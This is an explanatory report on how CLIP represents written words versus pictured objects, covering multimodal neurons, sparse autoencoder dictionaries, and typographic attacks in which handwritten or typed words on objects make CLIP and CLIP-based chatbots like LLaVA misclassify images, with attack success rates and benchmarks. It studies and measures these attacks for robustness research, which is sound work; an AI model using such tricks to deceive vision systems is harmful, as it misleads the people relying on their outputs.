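# Written Words and Pictured Objects in CLIP's Dictionary Features, and Typographic Attacks

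## How does CLIP recognise images, and what is a dictionary of its features?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The trained pair can sort photographs into categories without labelled examples of them, and many later systems for searching, segmenting and generating images use it as a component.

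CLIP can also read text in images, although nobody explicitly trained it to. In 2021 researchers found multimodal neurons in CLIP, which are single units that respond both to a thing and to its written name. They also showed that a word on a label can make the model misname the labelled object, which is called a typographic attack. More recently, researchers have begun to study neural networks with sparse dictionaries, which re-express a model's internal activity as many separate features, only a few of them active at a time. Such a dictionary might represent the written word and the pictured object with different features, or it might combine them as the neurons did.

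### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from 400 million image-text pairs that they gathered from the internet. They trained it on batches of 32,768 pairs. For every image $I$ and every text $t$ in a batch, the two networks produce vectors $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$, and the training procedure computes their cosine similarity:

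$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. A batch contains over a billion possible pairings of image and caption, of which only 32,768 are real. For each image, a softmax converts its similarities to all the captions into probabilities, and the loss is large when the true caption gets a low probability. The same calculation runs from each caption to all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two. This contrastive training rewards the use of anything in the image that helps distinguish the right caption from the other 32,767, whether or not it is an object.

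To classify a picture, one writes a sentence for every candidate class, usually "A photo of a {class}.", runs each through the text network, and chooses the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \text{sim}\big(I,\ \text{"A photo of a } c\text{."}\big)$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no training examples of the classes. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Putting the class name in a sentence raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging the vectors of 80 different sentences added another 3.5.

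The rule compares one vector for the whole image with one vector per class name, and it always picks a class from the list. If writing on a label turns the image vector towards the vector for "A photo of a pizza.", the score for pizza rises, whatever the object is.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

A photograph of a book cover often comes with a caption that contains the book's title. The model can then match the photograph to its caption by recognising the printed title alone, which lowers the training loss just as recognising a book would.

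In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat text in their images by running text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public collection of nearly two billion image-caption pairs. The software found text in 54.6% of the images. In 664 million pairs, a third of the total, the caption shared at least one word with that text. The paper's introduction puts this share above 90%, which is inconsistent with its own counts. About 15% of all caption words appeared exactly in the image, and about 30% did after allowing for the software's misspellings.

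OpenAI did not train CLIP on LAION-2B, though, and LAION-2B's makers had used CLIP to filter it, discarding pairs with a similarity below 0.28. A filter that already favours legible text would raise the LAION figures. Lin and colleagues therefore also looked at CC12M, a smaller collection assembled by fixed rules, without CLIP. There, 37% of images contained text, and only 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the picture, or 17% with loose matching. So web captions repeat visible words even when CLIP has not filtered them, but the LAION figures probably overstate how often they did in OpenAI's data.

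Their other experiments tested where CLIP's ability to read comes from. When they painted out all the detected text in LAION images, the mean similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting out similar areas at random positions lowered it only to 0.326. They also trained a new CLIP model on 100 million LAION pairs whose images had no detectable text. When they rendered single words on blank backgrounds and compared each image with the same word as text, the mean similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.163 for the new model. The new model's smaller training set and lower ImageNet accuracy (52.6% against 63.3%) don't seem to explain this gap, because a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs from another collection scored 0.268 on the rendered words with only 17.6% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's ability to read seems to come from the captions rather than from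 general competence.

### The vision transformer

OpenAI trained CLIP models with two kinds of image network. Five use ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three use vision transformers.

It cuts the image into squares and turns each into a vector, the patch token, to which it adds information about position. ViT-B/32, the smallest of OpenAI's three, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 squares of 32 pixels a side. One extra vector, the class token, starts out the same for every image. All the tokens then pass through a series of layers, and each layer makes two additions to them:

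$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

Here $Z^{l}$ holds all the tokens after layer $l$. MSA is attention, the step in which tokens exchange information through several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens, which sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of the tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to what is already there, and this running total, which every layer takes as input and adds to, is called the residual stream.

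At the end, the model discards the patch tokens, normalises the class token's final state and multiplies it by a matrix to get the image vector. So a word in the corner of a photograph affects the classification only if attention heads carry information from the word's patches to the class token, directly or through other patches. A dictionary of the patch tokens therefore describes something different from a dictionary of the class token.

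The additions allow the image vector to be split into one contribution per layer, head and patch. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for three existing vision transformers trained on LAION-2B. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet, accuracy dropped by only one to three points. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also changed little, so the last four attention layers write most of the final vector. The method counts only what a component writes directly into the output, so it misses the effect that earlier layers have through later ones.

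*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the first study of CLIP's neurons, used a ResNet with about four times the compute of a ResNet-50. Most work with dictionaries uses CLIP's vision transformers, so the results are hard to compare directly. If a written word and a pictured object share a neuron in the ResNet but have separate features in a transformer's dictionary, the difference may come from the dictionary or from the architecture. The sum over layers also doesn't hold for CLIP's ResNets, because they apply a nonlinear function after each addition.

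### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is a unit in a layer that outputs a single number, computed by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a transformer, the neurons are in the MLP blocks. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an earlier image classifier, fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. A multimodal neuron need not be polysemantic. If it fires for a photograph of a spider and for the word "spider", it is responding to one concept in two forms. This is just as much of a problem for anyone who wants to know which form was in the picture.

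The residual stream has no neurons in this sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if you scrambled the stream's coordinates with an invertible matrix and undid the scrambling in the weights that read them, the model would behave identically. No single coordinate is special, but a direction, which is a particular combination of coordinates, can carry meaning.

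Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere, since each active feature also produces a faint signal for the others, but the interference is small if few features are active at once. The researchers trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

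CLIP may represent some concepts as directions that are not single neurons. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the 2021 study, reports that CLIP often recognised the team's photographs of San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron. They supposed that the information lay in a direction or some more complicated structure.

Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, and dictionaries can find interpretable features even without superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had worked on the CLIP neuron study, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with newer architectural choices and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in its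 last layer easy to interpret. On this view, neurons had been hard to interpret because of the old design and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons in language models contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reached a similar view of another language model but granted that some neurons really are polysemantic.

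If these results hold for CLIP's transformers, there is less reason to replace MLP neurons with a dictionary. The results matter less for the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained after the fact on the activations of a larger one, that tries to find such directions. It writes an activation vector $x$, for instance the state of the class token after some layer, as

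$$x = \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $n_j$ is a direction of length one, and together they form the dictionary. The number $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not capture. An encoder, usually one matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function, computes the $f_j(x)$. The dictionary has many more directions than $x$ has coordinates. For example, *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) uses 30,000 directions for the class token of the last layer, a vector with at most 1,280 coordinates.

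Training minimises the squared length of the error. That alone would not give a useful dictionary, because with so many directions there are endless ways to add up to the same $x$. Something has to force the $f_j$ to be few. The older method adds a penalty on their sum, the L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. Because of the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder always slightly underestimates a feature's strength. If a single feature is present with true strength $a$ and the autoencoder's estimate is $f$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$.

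The alternative, top-k, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), top-k dictionaries reconstructed activations better than L1 ones at the same sparsity, and the gap widened with size. But a feature that never enters the top $k$ receives no training signal and stays dead unless an extra loss term revives it, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes. Dreyer and colleagues used top-k with $k=64$. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues trained both kinds on every layer of ViT-B/32.

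### Three features in two dimensions

A model with only two neurons could represent three things as directions of length one: pictured apples as $(1, 0)$, the written word "pizza" as $(0, 1)$, and snow as $(0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph of snow with strength 2 gives the activation $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. The first neuron's value is 1.2, the same as for a photograph of an apple with strength 1.2, so the neuron is polysemantic.

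Suppose a dictionary contains exactly these three directions, with $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Here are three ways it could account for the snow.

| Activations | Squared error | Sum of activations | L1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple 1.2, "pizza" 1.6 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| snow 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| snow 1.9 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.39 |

The first two reconstruct $x$ perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The third, which applies the shrinkage from the formula above, has the lowest loss. An encoder that measures the overlap of $x$ with each direction gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Top-k with $k=1$ keeps only the last, which is snow at its full strength.

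If an apple has a label reading "pizza" and both features have strength 1, then $x = (1, 1)$. The true activations add up to 2. But snow at 1.25 and apple at 0.25 also give exactly $(1, 1)$, and they add up to only 1.5, so their L1 penalty is lower. Top-k with $k=1$ activates only snow, at 1.4. In both cases, the dictionary's separate feature for the word is inactive even though the word is in the picture.

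Real dictionaries work in hundreds of dimensions, where directions overlap less. But CLIP's training pulls a picture of a thing and a picture of its written name towards similar captions, so one would expect their directions to lie close together.

### Ablation and steering

That a feature fires for text does not show that the classification depends on it. To find out, one has to change the feature and watch the output. Ablation sets a neuron, feature or head to zero. Gandelsman and colleagues used a variant, mean-ablation, which substitutes the component's average over many images, so that what remains looks more like an ordinary input to the rest of the network. Steering sets a feature to some chosen strength $s$. If one keeps the error term, both come to the same edit,

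$$x' = x + \big(s - f_j(x)\big)\, n_j$$

with $s = 0$ for ablation. If one drops the error term and passes on the dictionary's reconstruction instead, the output also changes because of everything the dictionary missed, and an experimenter has to subtract that before crediting the feature with anything.

In the labelled apple example, ablating the "pizza" feature turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, a plain apple, if the dictionary recorded the word as "pizza". If it recorded the word as "snow", the "pizza" feature is already zero, and ablating it has no effect.

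Dreyer and colleagues score a feature by how much the cosine similarity between an image and a text falls when they set the feature to zero. Rerunning the model for each of thousands of features is slow, so they estimate the fall by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the similarity with respect to it. Joseph and colleagues instead fixed a feature at a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of several thousand words. Of 12,000 features from one of the last layers, 1,322 passed their threshold for steerability, and about 100 sent practically all the probability to a single word. Many others did little or scattered the probability over hundreds of words. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, steering the features reached about 550 of 5,000 words and steering the neurons reached about 50.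 Part of that gap arises because the dictionary has far more features than the layer has neurons, so more features were tried. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that such strong steering may push the activations outside anything that occurred in training. If so, a feature's failure to steer is weak evidence of what it does at ordinary strength.

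## What did CLIP's single neurons respond to, and how does a written word mislead the model?

Before anyone trained a dictionary on CLIP, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined individual neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models. They concentrated on RN50x4, the mid-sized ResNet, which has about 2,560 neurons in that layer. All four models had multimodal neurons. The idea of a multimodal neuron came from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers described single neurons in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

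### How the researchers examined a neuron

For each neuron, the team recorded which dataset images and which English words, drawn as pictures, activated it most. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels by gradient steps until the neuron fires strongly, to show what the neuron detects.

Feature visualisation works badly on a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words, because it tends to draw only one of them or a nonsensical mixture of all. So the team developed a version that steers the drawing towards a chosen theme, or facet. They split the network into a lower part $g$, which turns an image $x$ into intermediate activations, and an upper part $f$, which turns those activations into the neuron's output. Then they trained a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to tell images of the theme from ordinary photographs using the lower activations. The drawing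 procedure maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The first term is the neuron's activation. The second multiplies each lower-layer activation by its gradient to estimate how much that activation contributes to the neuron, and $w$ gives more weight to contributions typical of the theme. With a text facet, the procedure produces images of words. An early visualisation of a neuron that responds to South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers then learned was the title of a South African television drama.

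Top images and visualisations show only what makes a neuron fire hardest, so for a few neurons the team sampled images from the whole range of activations. A person then labelled the images without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. One neuron responded to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and slogans. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him, while weaker activations often came from associates such as Mike Pence. This procedure measures how reliably a strong activation indicates the concept, but not how often the concept appears without activating the neuron.

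The researchers also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%.

### Spiders, money and the letters "-ing"

Neuron 244 of RN50x4 is the best-known multimodal neuron. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to pictures of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector from InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or to text.

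The finance neuron, number 1330, matters more for the attack. According to OpenAI's summary, it responds to images of piggy banks and to a string of three dollar signs. The words "price" and "cheap" activate it too. Other neurons in the layer each respond to a colour and to words associated with it. One fires for yellow things and for pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

Goh and colleagues found a handful of typographic neurons, which respond to spelling instead of meaning, such as one for "-ing", whose activation falls roughly with the number of letters one would have to change to get the target string. They suspect that these neurons help the model represent text it can't fully read. They found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although it could recognise the script and activate the neurons for the matching region of the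 world.

The team then measured the whole layer's response to written words by rendering each word as an image, recording the activations and subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are close in meaning, and "Francis", which is close in spelling. Without the subtraction, one pair of related words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, while a nearly identical pair scored 0.52 with it. Pictures of words therefore share a large component in this layer, which the researchers attributed to the black text on a white background. Even if the spider neuron's activation doesn't distinguish an animal from a word, the activations of other neurons in the same layer may.

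### One concept in two forms, or two concepts in one neuron

A multimodal neuron responds to a single concept, so when it activates we know the concept but not whether the image shows it or contains its written name. We can't tell which concept is in the picture from the activation of a polysemantic neuron, because it responds to several unrelated ones. People often confuse the two kinds of neuron because both respond to things that look nothing alike.

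A neuron can be both multimodal and polysemantic. One neuron responds to pictures of waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", so it is multimodal. It is also polysemantic because it responds to necklaces, which are unrelated to rubbish.

Reading may be a cause of polysemanticity in CLIP. Goh and colleagues noticed that the unrelated concepts in its polysemantic neurons often had suspicious links. For example, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They call a neuron conjoined when its concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here spelling, and the neuron generalises from each concept separately. They suggested that such neurons might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell similar strings apart, but had not ruled out coincidence.

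The distinction matters for dictionaries because the sparsity penalty favors splitting one kind of neuron much more than the other. Cat faces and car fronts, which shared a neuron in the earlier classifier, mostly appear in different images, so a dictionary can give each its own feature and activate only one at a time. But if a spider and the word "spider" move the activations in the same direction, a single feature can reconstruct either of them, and learning two would not lower the sparsity penalty. The dictionary would separate them only if the word and the animal also affect the activations differently, for example through the component that pictures of words share.

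### The attack

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name should have some of the effect of showing the object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and first noticed that it was learning to read, proposed testing this by writing on objects. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the two best-known results, in which CLIP classified a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank and an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

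To measure how often written text misleads the model, Goh and colleagues wrote a text eight times at fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They counted a success when the target class became the most likely, and ignored images that the model had already put in that class. Without the added text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. In one example, adding "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua made the model assign pizza a probability of 83.7% and cut the probability of the correct breed from 17.5% to 1.5%.

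| Text in the image | Target class | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | from a neuron | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | search over class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | from a neuron | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | from a neuron | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. An arbitrary word would probably do worse, because the team had picked these texts for their effectiveness, either by looking for neurons sensitive to particular strings or by trying all the short ImageNet class names. The attacks were tested on a linear probe, a classifier trained on CLIP's image activations with ImageNet labels. The probe doesn't use the text network, so the written word must have changed the image representation itself.

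Goh and colleagues compared the effect to the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People are slower and make more mistakes than when ink and word agree. When the team had CLIP classify such pictures by colour, it made errors at a very high rate. CLIP does the same amount of computation for every image, so it can't take longer on hard ones. The written word interferes with identifying the colour in both cases, but the experiment gives no evidence of a common mechanism.

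### Do the neurons cause the errors?

The proposed explanation has two links. The written text excites a concept neuron, and the neuron then raises the score of the class. Goh and colleagues expressed the second link with an approximation to CLIP's score for an image and a sentence:

$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\;\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the neurons in the layer studied, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the sentence's vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. Apart from the scaling, neuron $i$ adds its activation times the $i$-th entry of $W x_{\text{text}}$, so one can list the neurons that contribute most to any sentence. For "I feel bored", the main contributors are a relaxed neuron and a grumpy neuron.

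The team has strong evidence for the first link, from written word to neuron, because they directly recorded which rendered words activated which neurons. They tested the second link, from neuron to the word's score, only for emotions. For each emotion word, they took the neuron with the largest contribution, raised its activation while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the word's score went up.

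The OpenAI team did not test the two links together under attack. They could have put dollar signs on the poodle, held the finance neuron at its value for the clean photograph, and checked whether the answer returned to "poodle". OpenAI's summary describes the attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but the team did this by adding text, which also changed the rest of the layer. The finance neuron may have caused most of the effect, or it may have been one of hundreds of neurons that each contributed a little.

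The best evidence for the proposed explanation is that neurons could be used to predict attacks such as "meow" and a row of dollar signs, which a search over class names would miss because they aren't ImageNet classes. But "shark" came from a search over class names and worked better than either, so an attack can succeed without anyone first finding a neuron.

The approximation is also weakest for images that contain a written word, because it ignores the attention step that CLIP's ResNets use to combine an image's positions into one vector. Ignoring this step is harmless if all positions are alike, but when a word sits in one corner, the attention step could give its position more weight than the formula allows. In vision transformers, *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) later traced the written word's influence to a small set of attention heads.

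### The benchmarks

Goh and colleagues tested the attack by putting typed text on ImageNet photographs. Researchers have since built several image sets to measure it. These sets differ in how many wrong answers are available and whether each picture has a clean version.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, collected 180 images of 20 objects with 8 attack words on notes. Later papers often call this set "Disentangling", though Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, count 171 images of 19 objects. Twenty objects with eight words each make 160 images, so the original 180 probably include one clean photograph per object, and 171 fits the same pattern with one object missing. If so, a score on the full set slightly overstates how well a model resists the attack, because some of the images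 contain no attack word.

PAINT, which is named after a defence, has 110 photographs of 89 everyday objects with notes on them. Azuma and Matsui made a larger test, RTA-100, with 1,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. They wrote the name of a different object in the set on a coloured tag, for instance "pen" on a frisbee's tag, and photographed the object with its tag from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. The model has to choose among the names of all the objects and all the tags.

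Synthetic sets are easier to make. Azuma and Matsui drew wrong class names at random places on the images of ten standard datasets, varying the font, size and colour. Hufe and colleagues did much the same with ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both sets allow a fair comparison because the same pictures exist without the text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) wanted more natural-looking text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, they used an image-editing model to add neon signs, billboards, speech balloons and four other kinds of lettering to 5,000 ImageNet-100 images. The editing model sometimes garbles the words in the resulting dataset, ImageNet-100-Text-D.

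*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of real photographs of typographic attacks, with 1,162 images, 660 object labels and 206 attack words. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, and each photograph shows an object beside a handwritten note. Each photograph also has two edited versions. NoSCAM covers the writing with the colour of the note, and SynthSCAM puts the same word back in a typed font. A model chooses between only two labels, the object and the attack word. The note is present in all three versions, so a difference in the model's choices between NoSCAM and SCAM comes from the writing and not from the paper.

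### How often the attack works now

Liu and colleagues measured five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, all trained on LAION-2B. In the table's model names, the letters give the model's size, from B to bigG, and the number is the patch width in pixels. The two SCAM columns come from Westerhoff and colleagues. OpenCLIP released two versions of ViT-g/14, and these columns use the one whose RTA-100 score matches Liu and colleagues' result. All figures are percentage accuracy without any defence.

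| Model | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D | NoSCAM | SCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 59.1 | 54.6 | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.9 | 54.6 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 99.1 | 62.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 83.8 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 99.2 | 63.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.8 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
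| Mean | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 99.1 | 65.5 |

Only the last two columns show the same scenes with and without the writing, and the mean drop between them is 34 points. Subtracting the RTA-100, Disentangling or PAINT column from the first column does not isolate the effect of the writing, because those datasets show different objects and offer different lists of labels. The same subtraction is doubtful for ImageNet-100-Text-D, because Liu and colleagues took the clean and the edited images from two separately published 100-class subsets of ImageNet.

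Accuracy also depends on the choice of labels and prompts. Westerhoff and colleagues ran RTA-100 with two labels per image and got 64.2% for ViT-B/16, compared with 56.4% in the table. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Azuma and Matsui got 47.2% on RTA-100 with the full list of labels, and Westerhoff and colleagues got 51.4% with two. Their prompts also differed, but the small gap suggests that when this model is wrong, it has usually chosen the written word rather than some third label.

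Where the pictures do match, Azuma and Matsui's typed words cut the average accuracy of ViT-B/32 over ten datasets from 61.6% to 34.6%. They also tested RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP's image network. When RegionCLIP was given the correct boxes, drawing a wrong name in each box lowered its average precision on the COCO dataset from 65.5 to 25.0.

Across 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by an average of 26 points with handwritten words and 36 points with typed words. Typed text also fooled a model on about 95% of the images where handwriting did. Synthetic tests therefore find nearly all the failures that handwriting causes but overstate how often a handwritten note would succeed. Handwriting hardly changed the accuracy of thirteen models, all small and trained on relatively little data. These models were already less accurate on clean images and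 had probably not learned to read well enough for the text to matter. Without them, the average drop from handwriting is about 30 points.

OpenAI's original models do worst. The accuracy of RN50x4, the model in which Goh and colleagues found the spider and finance neurons, falls from 98.2% to 32.9%. With only two labels to choose from, it therefore picks the written word about two times in three. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 falls from 99.1% to 40.1%. Size alone doesn't protect a model, and smaller patches tend to make it more vulnerable. Larger notes also reduce accuracy more.

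Training data makes a big difference to accuracy on SCAM. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their training images. One trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, scored 88.7%. Another, trained only on the CommonPool image-caption pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had rated as good matches, scored 71.2%. On the clean images, they scored 98.0% and 98.5%. This suggests that filtering training data with CLIP passes CLIP's reliance on legible text to the new model.

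The weakness also affects chatbots that use CLIP to process images. Several versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, share one image network, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images. Alone, this network scores 33.9% on SCAM. When Westerhoff and colleagues asked LLaVA which of the two labels named the object, a version with an 8-billion-parameter language model scored 39.5%, and one with a 34-billion-parameter language model scored 84.9%. Both used the same image network, so its output must still have contained information about the object in most of the cases where CLIP's own classification rule chose the word.

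## Are the word and the object separable in CLIP before any dictionary is trained?

The LLaVA results suggest that the image network often still records an object that CLIP misnames. But LLaVA's language model uses the patch tokens, while CLIP classifies with the image vector alone, so the object might be present in the patches and missing from the vector. The word and the object are separable in the vector if it contains both and some simple operation can remove either one and leave the other. Several groups have tested this without a dictionary, using linear maps, probes, attention heads and image generators.

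### Pictures of words and pictures of things

Materzyńska and colleagues first tested whether CLIP's image network links a written word to pictures of what it names. Using only the image network, they compared each photograph with pictures of the class names written on a white background and chose the most similar one. This gave the right name 10.6% of the time on ImageNet and 15.6% on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Guessing would give 0.1% and 0.27%. Ordinary classification with the text network, without tuned prompts, scored 56.7% and 37.3%. So the image network does link photographs to written words, but much more weakly than CLIP links photographs to sentences such as "an image of a playground".

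In their other test, they rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters as images, and CLIP had to match each image to the right string among 20,000. It succeeded for 76.4% of the real words and 61.8% of the nonsense strings. No object corresponds to a random string, so CLIP must be able to recognise letters without relying on their meaning.

In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) concluded that CLIP's image network represents a written word differently from a picture of the thing. They adapted a test from psychology. People take longer to name a picture with a word on it if the word is close in meaning to the picture, which psychologists interpret as a sign that words and pictures activate the same representations. The researchers looked for the same pattern in ViT-B/32 by putting 150 words on each of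 274 pictures. When both the words and the candidate labels were everyday names, CLIP changed its answer for 74% of the pictures, but the word and the picture were about as close in meaning when the answer changed as when it didn't. Writing "animal" on every picture made all the image vectors more alike, and it affected pictures of animals no differently from the rest.

The matching test is more direct evidence than the pattern of errors because it compares the vectors themselves, and it shows some overlap. Together, the two studies suggest that a picture of a word and a picture of the thing it names have mostly different vectors with a small part in common.

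### Projections that keep or remove spelling

If the vectors are mostly different, a linear map might separate them. Materzyńska and colleagues trained such maps on the 512-dimensional vectors of ViT-B/32. Each map is a matrix $W$ that projects the image and text vectors into a lower-dimensional space, where they are compared as usual.

Each training example had five parts: an ImageNet photograph, its class name as text, a picture of a string, the same string as text, and the photograph with the string drawn on it. Half of the strings were nonsense. Of the pairs one can form from these, three share what the photograph shows:

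- the photograph and its class name
- the photograph with the string on it and the class name
- the photograph with and without the string

Three others share what is written:

- the picture of the string and the string as text
- the photograph with the string on it and the string as text
- the photograph with the string on it and the picture of the string

For every pair there is a loss $\ell$ of the same kind that CLIP's own training uses. One projection learns to spell and the other learns to forget spelling:

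$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spell}} = \sum_{\text{written}} \ell \;-\; \sum_{\text{visual}} \ell \;+\; \gamma\,\|I - WW^{\top}\|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{\text{visual}} \ell \;-\; \sum_{\text{written}} \ell \;+\; \gamma\,\|I - WW^{\top}\|$$

The last term, with $\gamma = 0.5$, pushes the directions in $W$ towards length one and right angles to each other, which keeps the map from stretching some parts of the space and flattening others. Without this term, the forgetting projection's accuracy on plain ImageNet photographs fell to 12.9%. The final versions kept all three pairs that each projection should bring together, but only one of the pairs that it should push apart. The spelling projection worked best with 64 dimensions and the forgetting projection with 256.

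The table gives the percentage of correct matches on held-out data.

| What CLIP has to match | Full vector | Spelling projection | Forgetting projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its class name | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photograph with a word on it to the object's name | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Photograph with a word on it to that word as text | 62.6 | 90.3 | 0.2 |
| Picture of a real word to the word as text | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
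| Picture of a nonsense string to the string as text | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph with a word on it to the same photograph without it | 90.0 | 1.2 | 97.8 |

The 64-dimensional space reads words better than the full vector does and contains next to nothing about the object. The object information is lost even without the subtracted loss terms that push the pictures away. A version trained without them, on only one kind of pair, the picture of a string and the string as text, had just 1% accuracy on photographs. The directions that are best for reading words are apparently of little use for recognising objects.

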